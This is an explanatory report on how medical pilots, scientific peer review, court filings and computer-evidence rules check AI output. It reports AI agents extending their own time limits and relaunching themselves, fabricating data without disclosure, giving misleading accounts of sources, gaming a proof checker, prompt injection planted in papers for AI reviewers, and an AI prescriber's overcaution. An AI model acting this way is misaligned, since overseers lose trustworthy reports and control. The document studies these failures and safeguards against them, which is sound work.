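An earlier pilot in Utah shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

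The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations, according to a summary that the website Human Progress quotes. Neither physician agreed with the other 3% or so, and the error rate would have been the same or higher if both had been required to agree. In the remaining 28% of cases the AI passed the patient to a physician, and physicians judged this overcautious in 31% of their reviews. An overcautious AI wastes time and money, but it is much less dangerous than one that renews too readily.

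Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review, which is useful because a company's physicians may hesitate to find fault with its product.

### Limits on what the AI can prescribe

The acne pilot has a safeguard that works whatever the AI's error rate. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), so a wrong choice will usually mean irritated skin or acne that does not improve. The same 3% would be much harder to accept for Doctronic's drugs, which treat conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression.

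*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook and urges wariness about the pilots that would follow Doctronic's. The acne pilot addresses some of that concern because it covers fewer and milder drugs. It would address less if Utah later took 500 acne cases without incident as evidence that the AI could prescribe tablets.

The agreement makes such an expansion hard to make quietly. Nolla may not use its relief from state rules for any service outside its written proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's outputs, so the company has a reason to keep looking for errors after the 500th patient, when physicians check only a sample.

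A larger sample would reveal a problem sooner. If the error rate jumped to 5% and physicians checked 20 patients a week, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. In those four weeks, an AI with 1,000 patients would make about 50 errors.

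## Scientific pipelines: records and reviews built around human researchers

In Utah's acne pilot, physicians can see the same photographs and answers that the AI used. But journal reviewers usually read only the finished paper, and they trust that the authors ran the analysis it describes.

Suppose a hospital team tests a blood pressure drug on 400 patients and has an AI agent analyse the results. The team's protocol, written before the trial, required comparing the average blood pressure of treated and untreated patients after 12 weeks and leaving missing readings blank. The agent concludes in its paper that the drug works. In the US, misconduct rules, record-keeping rules and peer review all offer some protection against a false conclusion, but all three were developed when people did the analysis.

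### How the rules are worded

The federal misconduct rules, 42 CFR Part 93, cover research that the US Public Health Service supports. Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation* reproduces an older text that defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Honest error is not misconduct. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice and misconduct committed "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly".

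If the hospital's agent invents readings for patients who missed an appointment, the paper contains made-up data. But investigators still have to show what some person knew or intended, and the scientists may have known nothing. "Recklessly" is the term most likely to apply to them, since in law it generally means ignoring a known risk. A scientist who has read that agents invent missing data, and who submits an agent's paper without opening the data file, might have been reckless. One who had good reason to trust the software probably made an honest error. The journal could still retract the paper, but nobody would be penalized for misconduct. Officials had proposed definitions of "recklessly" and "honest error" when they revised Part 93 in 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), so the distinction mattered before agents did much research.

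Part 93 also gives the team a reason to keep its agent's logs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), missing records count as evidence of misconduct if the scientist intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed them, or had the opportunity to keep them and did not.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has separate rules for electronic records in 21 CFR 11.10. Organisations must validate their systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance", limit access to authorised individuals, and keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails (eCFR). The trails must independently record operators' actions that create, modify or delete records, and changes must not obscure earlier entries (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

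These rules would work well if the agent edited a patient's reading, because the trail would show the old value, the new value and the time of the change. They would help much less if the agent left the records unchanged but analysed them in 20 ways and reported the most impressive result. Validation is also difficult, for the same reason that auditors cannot rely on testing an agent once.

Peer review depends more on custom than on regulation, and reviewers miss even errors that they could check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 citations to nonexistent sources, found in 53 papers, or about 1% of those accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. A reviewer can expose a false citation by searching for its title, but no such search will reveal an analysis that the paper leaves out.

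### One result from data to paper

The table shows what the agent did with the blood pressure result. In every row, the agent departs from the protocol, but the paper still looks normal.

| Stage | What the protocol says | What the agent could do | What a reviewer would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Use all 400 patients | Leave out 30 patients who did badly on the drug | Results for "eligible patients" |
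| Code | Leave missing readings blank | Fill the gaps with invented readings | A complete table |
| Runs | Run one analysis | Run 20 | A description of one |
| Choice of result | Report blood pressure at 12 weeks | Report week 8, which looks better | A finding for week 8, presented as the plan |
| Write-up | Disclose every change | Mention none of them | A tidy account of the method |

Extra runs matter because each one is another chance to get a positive result by luck. By the usual standard, an analysis of a useless drug has a 5% chance of making it look effective. If the agent runs 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Human researchers have long raised their chances of a false positive this way too, sometimes without realising it,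 but an agent can do it in minutes.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that when an experiment reached its two-hour limit, an early version of the system edited the code to allow four hours. In another case, it added a command that made the program relaunch itself. These changes do not necessarily make a result false, but a paper stating that every experiment stopped after two hours would be wrong, and a reviewer could not tell.

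### Four ways an AI scientist can go wrong

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a research problem so that the models could not have learned the answers from the internet. Each system had to develop a method for classifying sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. A rule might accept a sequence only if it contained exactly three triangles and its fourth shape was red.

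The researchers looked for four failures, and built a separate experiment for each.

1. Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method on conveniently easy datasets. The systems chose four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The easiest level's share then rose from 18% to 47%.

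2. Data leakage means letting a method learn from the test it will later take. The researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so even a method that found the true rule should have scored only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system peeked at the answers. But The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs, because it had swapped the supplied data for a smaller or invented dataset. Its papers sometimes failed to disclose this. In one run, Agent Laboratory's log explained that invented data would allow faster prototyping, and its paper did not mention the change.

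3. Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Given two equally valid measures, neither system showed clear signs of picking the flattering one. Agent Laboratory was influenced by which measure came first in its instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs.

4. Post hoc selection bias means choosing which experiment to report after seeing the final test scores. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the worst experiment now had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the worst experiment before, but after the reversal it chose it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

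The fourth failure is mostly a design fault. Both systems pass the test scores to the component that chooses an experiment, and engineers could withhold those scores. The undisclosed datasets are closer to overreach, since the instructions supplied the data and a script for loading it. The misconduct rules fit both problems poorly because neither problem requires intent to deceive.

The exact rates are less useful today. The study covers two systems, and their models are now old.

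### What auditors gain from logs and code

Luo and colleagues then had an AI model audit research projects, half of which contained one of the four failures. When the model read only each project's paper, it classified 51% of the projects correctly, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly.

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), a newer version published in October 2026, adds undisclosed changes to datasets as a fifth category. Accuracy was 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. A paper that describes one experiment reads the same whether the agent ran only that one or picked the best of 20, but the log would list all 20.

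The auditor had an easier job than a journal would, because its instructions described each failure it was looking for and the researchers had planted some of the failures themselves. With logs and code, the 2025 version caught 78% of the flawed projects but flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were flawed, it would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag about 270. An editor could use the flags to choose papers for closer review, but rejecting a paper because of a flag would be unfair.

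### Data from an empty file

Later models also invent data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave each of seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. Human annotators examined the reports and the record of each run, and found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%). The share of runs with problems was 34.2% when they included work that was unsound but not misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one task and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12.

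Three of the tasks supplied a data file with no usable data. All seven models generated artificial data in all three, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. One file, meant to hold machine sensor readings, contained only column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file.

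Pressure explains part of this. When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pushed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models generated artificial data just as often, but they usually disclosed it. An easy improvement for the hospital team would be to tell its agent that an incomplete analysis is acceptable.

No model peeked at test data or reported only favourable measures in the tasks designed to tempt it to do so, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the well-known prohibitions of data science but not to stop when evidence is missing. Every task was designed to provoke a failure, so the 34.2% is weak evidence about ordinary research, where data files are rarely empty.

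Some of the models also left misleading explanations. Kimi had to write up a laboratory procedure from a notebook with gaps. It filled one gap with a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and attributed the added details to a comparison with the literature. An auditor who trusted this account would have believed the number had a source.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

AI now reviews many papers, whether or not the conference intended it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. The estimate comes from detection software, which can be wrong about individual reviews.

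Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether AI reviewers would accept fabricated research. An agent wrote papers about experiments it had never run, and three OpenAI models scored them. The researchers set a threshold at which the reviewers would accept about 32% of real conference submissions, matching the conference's own rate. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their results. At a slightly lower threshold, the highest rate was 82%.

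The reviewers noticed some problems, but this often had little effect on their scores. One of the models, o4-mini, gave scores high enough for acceptance to at least half of the papers it flagged. When the researchers told the reviewers to check for fabrication, the share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

A conference could fix this by refusing to accept a flagged paper until a senior reviewer has approved it, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. With these AI reviewers, however, senior reviewers would have to check many real papers, because the most accurate model flagged 45% of them while catching 82% of the fabricated ones. The models are old and could not run code. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison, and people who saw only the same papers might have accepted many of the fabricated ones too.

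Newer AI reviewers can be quite good at finding errors that are visible in a paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 real papers, 357 in total, such as a wrong sign in an equation or a misquoted source. The best of twelve systems found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning, and most systems raised few false alarms. Two small models that their developers had trained specifically on reviewing found almost none. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

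Tools helped where a model lacked information. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the papers an author cites. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. But all the planted errors were in the text, so a reviewer that found every one could still miss the hospital agent's 19 unreported analyses.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers did better than the top human reviewers on some dimensions but had recurring weaknesses. Unlike people, AI reviewers are vulnerable to prompt injection. Authors have hidden instructions in papers to win favourable AI reviews, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that the models it tested were still susceptible.

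*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if authors and reviewers adapt to each other. In the model, authors either explore uncertain questions or write whatever is likely to be accepted, and reviewers either check carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. If *y* is the share of superficial reviews, writing for acceptance has an advantage of α + β*y* over exploring, where α is the advantage when every review is careful and β is the amount added when every review is superficial. A similar formula applies to reviewers. As more authors write for acceptance, there are more papers to check, and a superficial review saves more time.

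With the numbers Liu and colleagues chose, authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than 25% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than half of authors write for acceptance. Above both thresholds, each habit strengthens the other. The community then publishes as many papers as before, but they are worth 40% less to science.

The numbers are illustrative, and the loss depends on assuming that papers written for acceptance are worth less. The 21% of ICLR reviews written by AI therefore doesn't show that the conference is close to the 25% threshold, and an AI-written review can be careful. The more useful result is that small reforms may fail once both habits are established, because a careful reviewer still faces just as many papers.

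### More results than anyone can check

The same pressure is building outside peer review. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists spent most of that time on more research and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, and found substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

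Laboratories are a large part of the reason. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less there. A team that once had ten ideas and tested five may now have 100 and still test five. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also calls validation the new bottleneck. Both studies come from a company that sells AI to scientists and so has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

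Scientists do not check all the output they get from AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output, for example by asking for a correction, after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers elsewhere. They followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise, which is sensible if they have time to check only some of the output.

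### Preregistration, logs and reruns

If the hospital team publicly preregistered its protocol, a reader can compare the protocol with the paper and see that the agent reported week 8 instead of week 12. Some journals go further with Registered Reports, in which they judge the plan first and promise to publish whatever the result. Liu and colleagues propose extending this format to conferences, partly because it reduces the reward for a result that only looks good.

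An agent weakens preregistration if it has the data before the plan is written, because it can run 20 analyses in an afternoon and then write a plan for the best one. To prevent this, the team can withhold the real data and have the agent write its code using a practice file with the same columns and made-up numbers. Someone else then runs the code once on the real patient data, so the agent can't choose an analysis based on its result. This suits a trial with a clear question better than exploratory work, where scientists look at the data to find out what to ask.

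Logs help detect departures that a plan cannot prevent. Luo and colleagues want journals to require complete logs and code for research that agents do on their own, though they acknowledge the cost of storage and the difficulty with proprietary systems. The FDA's requirement that an audit trail record actions "independently" is a good standard for these logs. The computer that runs the agent's code should write them where the agent cannot edit them, because a summary written by the agent might cite a source it never consulted.

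A rerun checks the result itself. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of an earlier version of The AI Scientist in which five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Rerunning the code on the original data would expose many such numbers. Rerunning it on the agent's own data file will reproduce the agent's result, even if the agent invented some of the readings in that file.

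New data provide a stronger test. If the drug is useless and the agent found its result by picking the best of 20 independent analyses, that analysis has a 5% chance of succeeding again with new patients. Requiring it to succeed both times lowers the chance of a false finding from 64% to about 3%. New test data may cost very little for a computer experiment, but the hospital would have to run another trial.

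### Why proofs are easier to check than measurements

Some results can be checked without trusting whoever produced them. Anyone can confirm that 2,021 equals 43 × 47 by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of whether the person who found them was honest, guessed or used an AI.

A proof checker such as Lean extends this to mathematics. The author writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small, ordinary program then checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails. The checker applies the same rules every time, as institutions have long assumed software does. The entire argument is in the file, so there are no unreported runs or discarded data that could make the theorem false. Readers can repeat the check on their own computers.

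Mathematicians still have to check that the theorem matches what its author claims. The DeepMind agent that redefined its symbols produced a proof that passed the checker but proved something trivial. They therefore need to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The checker could also have a bug, and running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

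A laboratory has no equivalent, because a measurement is a claim about something that happened outside the file. A blood pressure of 142 in the hospital's data looks the same whether a nurse measured it or the agent made it up. Software can reject an impossible value such as 1,420, but invented data can be plausible, as Claude's bearing temperatures were.

Better instruments would narrow the gap. A blood pressure monitor could digitally sign each reading with a key that the agent cannot reach, but the signature could not prove that the cuff was on the right patient's arm.

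For now, people are usually present to notice such things. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* says that today's robotic laboratories run routine experiments under considerable supervision, using protocols that humans provide, but predicts that future ones will be highly automated. When nobody is in the room, the best check on a surprising measurement will be for another laboratory to repeat it with its own samples and instruments.

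## Court filings: a signature that stands for checking

Although a judge can look up a cited case in minutes, courts accept most filings without checking anything first, because they rely on the person who signed.

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. The builder's lawyer files a brief (a written argument) asking the judge to dismiss the case and citing 30 earlier decisions. The court clerk records the brief but doesn't check that the decisions exist. The homeowner's lawyer will probably look up the important ones, and the judge may look up some before ruling.

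### Rule 11

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the signature its force. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (as quoted by the law firm Finnegan), that its purpose is proper, its legal arguments are not frivolous, and its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to. Under an older wording, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the signature also certified that the signer had read the paper. A judge can punish a false certification with sanctions, such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's costs.

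The rule has had roughly this form since 1983. *Reasonable Inquiry Under Rule 11* explains that the rule's drafters wanted to make courts more efficient and to discourage delaying or abusive tactics by lawyers. They were thinking of people who knew an argument was bad or had not bothered to find out.

The arrangement saves a lot of work, because the builder's lawyer has to read the 30 decisions anyway to write a good brief, and a clerk who looked them all up would mostly repeat that reading. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes an earlier description of courts as "essentially passive instruments of government" that rely on the parties to frame the issues.

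### What lawyers expected of a research tool

A traditional legal database stores decisions that courts have issued. A search may miss the best case or return an irrelevant one, but it does not make up a case. Lawyers therefore learned to check whether a case was relevant and whether a higher court had overturned it, but they had little reason to check whether it existed.

A chatbot can fail in that way. If the builder's lawyer asks for a case that supports an argument, the chatbot may produce a convincing name, court, date and quotation for a case that does not exist. Invented output like this is usually called a hallucination. Bush cites earlier rulings which found that hallucinations are more likely when little or no real authority supports what the user wants. Invented cases will therefore tend to appear where an argument is weakest and a judge most needs to see a real decision.

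Legal publishers now sell AI tools that retrieve real documents and then write an answer from them. This helps, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in such tools. The rates may be lower now.

Some lawyers have relied on the old expectation as a defence. In a California case from May 2025, a lawyer whose filing contained an invented case told the judge that the publisher LexisNexis had advertised that its AI tool provided "hallucination-free legal citations". Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the case ended in a fine and a referral to the bar, the body that disciplines lawyers. The publisher's promise may have made the lawyer's trust understandable, but the lawyer still had to check the citations.

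### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started this database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The best breakdown is by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, and covers the 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the US.

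People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest involve others, such as expert witnesses and judges. The UK has a similar pattern. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists 64 of 100 entries under self-represented people and 18 under lawyers.

The split matters because professional discipline applies only to the lawyers. A judge can still fine people who have no lawyer, as one court in Washington State did when it struck out a couple's filing and fined them $100. But they have no licence or professional reputation to lose, and they may never have heard of Rule 11. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison (2025) quotes, points out that most people in the US cannot afford a lawyer, so it is unsurprising that they depend on free or cheap AI tools. Discipline is fairly unusual even among the lawyers.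 Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, about one in five.

The database lists decisions in which a court noticed and discussed the problem. If neither the homeowner's lawyer nor the judge looks up an invented case, it will never appear there. Some entries may also have nothing to do with AI. In a Missouri case, the court eventually accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors, but the case is still on the list.

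Charlotin himself concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem, given how few cases he has found. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) likewise calls the number a "drop in the ocean" of US litigation. Their argument is persuasive about the cases courts have caught, but much less so about the ones courts have missed, which could do more harm because a judge may have relied on them. A court could estimate the true rate by checking every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen filings.

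### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began as an ordinary injury claim against the airline Avianca. The passenger's lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

The ordinary safeguards worked at this point, because Avianca's lawyers and the judge both questioned the citations. The passenger's lawyers stood by the citations and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated the copies too, and they contained more false citations.

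In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an opinion the software had made up. By Charlotin's account, Castel punished them for failing to check the cases and for standing by them when they should have corrected the record. He found bad faith in their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

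### A $30,000 penalty

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a more defiant pair of lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a dispute about a 2022 fireworks show in Tennessee. In its first review of the briefs, the court found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact.

The court ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every cited case from Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, and to highlight the passages they had quoted. It also told them to explain who wrote the briefs, whether anyone had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. This was a good test because an honest lawyer could pass it in an afternoon, but nobody could produce a Westlaw copy of a case that did not exist. The lawyers refused to comply and told the court that its order was void.

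In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined the two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, as LawSites' *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) reports. The court could not use Rule 11, which applies to trial courts. The equivalent appeals rule allowed only costs and fees, so the judges based the fines on their inherent power to punish bad faith.

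Bush adopts a standard from a California case, under which no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whatever its source. The court never found that the lawyers had used AI, and it didn't need to, because the standard applies equally to citations from a chatbot, a careless assistant or a lawyer who invents cases deliberately.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's second reader

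Even a large firm, which should have enough reviewers, can file a motion with errors. Sullivan & Cromwell has more than 900 lawyers and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), a reputation as one of the top US firms. Its emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case, filed on 9 April 2026, contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the bankruptcy code. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors.

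Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, apologised to the judge in a letter dated 18 April, which Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes at length. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and it tracked completion. The people preparing the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy, and a separate citation review failed to catch the errors.

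A second reader who checks only a citation's format can miss an invented case. But Dietderich also attributed some of the errors wholly or partly to manual mistakes, and the review missed those too. So the review was probably weak in general, not just poorly suited to catching AI errors.

The opposing lawyers did better, perhaps because they stood to benefit if the citations were wrong. Courts cannot always count on such an opponent. In a Connecticut case from November 2025, a lawyer cited three invented cases in a filing against someone who had no lawyer. The judge, whom Charlotin quotes, said this left no adversary capable of pointing out the false citations, so the court had to spend its own time investigating.

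### Mostly faults

Most of these cases are software faults, in which a chatbot produced false text that its user did not want and the user filed it. The chatbot did not bypass a barrier or use a credential it was supposed to leave alone, so the cases are poor evidence of overreach by AI agents. They also show little sign of delegated misconduct, in which a lawyer tells the software to invent a case.

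One Kentucky case is less clear-cut. A lawyer said he had found the relevant cases himself, entered them into ChatGPT and asked it only to highlight the favourable arguments, but his filing contained three invented cases. If his account is right, the software went beyond its instructions, but nothing suggests it did so to overcome an obstacle, so this still looks like a fault.

The database does show clearly how people treat a tool that usually works. Three years after *Mata*, lawyers at a leading firm still filed citations they could have looked up.

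### Do penalties deter?

The publicity around *Mata* did not stop lawyers from making the same mistake. Vaquill counts four US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many people had expected the publicity to be enough, including the software developer Simon Willison, who predicted in 2023 that it would "inoculate" lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) calls that assumption naive.

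The largest penalties rose over the same period. One Oregon case cost the lawyers about $110,000, including legal fees. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. But only 158 of the 587 lawyer cases list a sum of money, and the median among those is $3,000. Courts are also inconsistent. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, while the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

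More cases and higher penalties do not prove that deterrence failed, because lawyers also began using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the number of cases doubled, the error rate would have fallen by a third.

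Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to fabricated citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better detection probably explains little of the increase, since people would then have found more old cases too. This objection is fairly weak, because courts rarely go back to a finished case to check its citations, so greater alertness would mainly reveal new cases.

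The number of recorded cases has recently started to fall, probably in part because cases take time to find. Robert reports 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The quarterly figures imply about 940 cases from before 2026, but the database listed only 719 in January, so more than 200 older cases apparently came to light later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

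Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Research at Stanford supports him. According to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, it found that the newest models almost never invent references. If better models and tools are the main cause, the decline provides little evidence about whether sanctions work.

Fines alone may be a weak incentive. Suppose the builder's lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs five minutes to check each of the 30 citations, so checking them all costs $1,000. A lawyer who cared only about money and faced a possible $3,000 fine would check only if the chance of being fined was above one in three. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their licence, but they won't check for those reasons unless they suspect that a citation could be false.

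Penalties probably do more to discourage lawyers from lying afterwards, because by then they know about the problem. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point when it suspended the two lawyers.

### Certificates

Some courts now ask for a promise beyond the signature. Florida has changed its rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certification about AI in all its cases but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certificates for two years, but only from the firm it had sanctioned.

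Rule 11 already makes the signer vouch for the law in a filing, so a certificate adds little for a lawyer who ignores that duty. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell had completed training and still did not follow the policy. A certificate is more useful for people without lawyers, who may learn from the form that AI can invent cases.

A certificate that covers only AI use would not apply to a false citation copied from someone else's brief, and a lawyer may not realise that a familiar database now includes AI. Florida's wording is better because it covers the citations themselves.

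A signature is also weak evidence that the signer had time to check the filing. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and later took responsibility for its invented authorities. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules, but sanctioned only the colleagues, fining them $3,000.

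### Checking citations when a brief arrives

A computer can do the simplest part of the inquiry. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time. Hicks, who writes for the organisation, says it also has a service for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it cannot find. A court could run this check as soon as someone files a brief and send the results to both sides.

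An automatic check that takes one minute would cost the builder's lawyer about $7 instead of $1,000, so it would be worth doing even if the chance of a $3,000 fine were only one in 400. It would also help people without lawyers, whether they filed the false citation or have to answer it.

But it catches only one kind of error. The table applies Hicks's list of common mistakes to the builder's brief.

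| Problem in the brief | Would a lookup catch it? | What else would? |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that no court issued | Yes | Searching for the case by hand |
| A real decision about fences, cited as if it covered roofs | No | Reading the decision |
| A real decision that a higher court has overturned | No | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| An admission that the builder did not need to make | No | A lawyer who knows the case |

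The last three problems may become more important as invented cases become rarer. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with 30 real citations looks more trustworthy than one with a fake, so a judge who sees that all the cited cases exist might read it less carefully.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because no collection of decisions is complete. If a collection lacks 2% of real decisions, a brief with 30 genuine citations has a 45% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.98^30). A court should therefore ask the filer for a copy of each flagged case rather than reject the brief automatically. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to require copies of all unpublished cases from the start. The copies should come from the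 issuing court or an established database, because ChatGPT had written the copies that the lawyers in *Mata* supplied.

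## Computer records as evidence: the presumption that the machine worked

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. A prosecutor who relies on a computer record therefore usually does not need anyone to vouch for the computer.

Suppose a shop's accounting software shows £5,000 more in the till than the manager can find, and prosecutors charge her with theft. They can use a printout from the software as evidence without first proving that the software works. If she produces evidence that it may have gone wrong, they must prove that it was working. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. It avoids a lot of unnecessary proof, since most printouts are accurate and undisputed. But to challenge the printout, the manager needs evidence about software that she does not control and probably does not understand.

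### From section 69 to the presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once put the burden on the party relying on a computer record. A court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if that party showed that two conditions were met. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes both. First, there had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. Second, the computer had to have been "operating properly", or any fault must not have affected the document.

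This test could be easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, without requiring a computer expert. But the test became a nuisance as computers spread, because people relying on another organisation's printout often could not show how its computer had been running.

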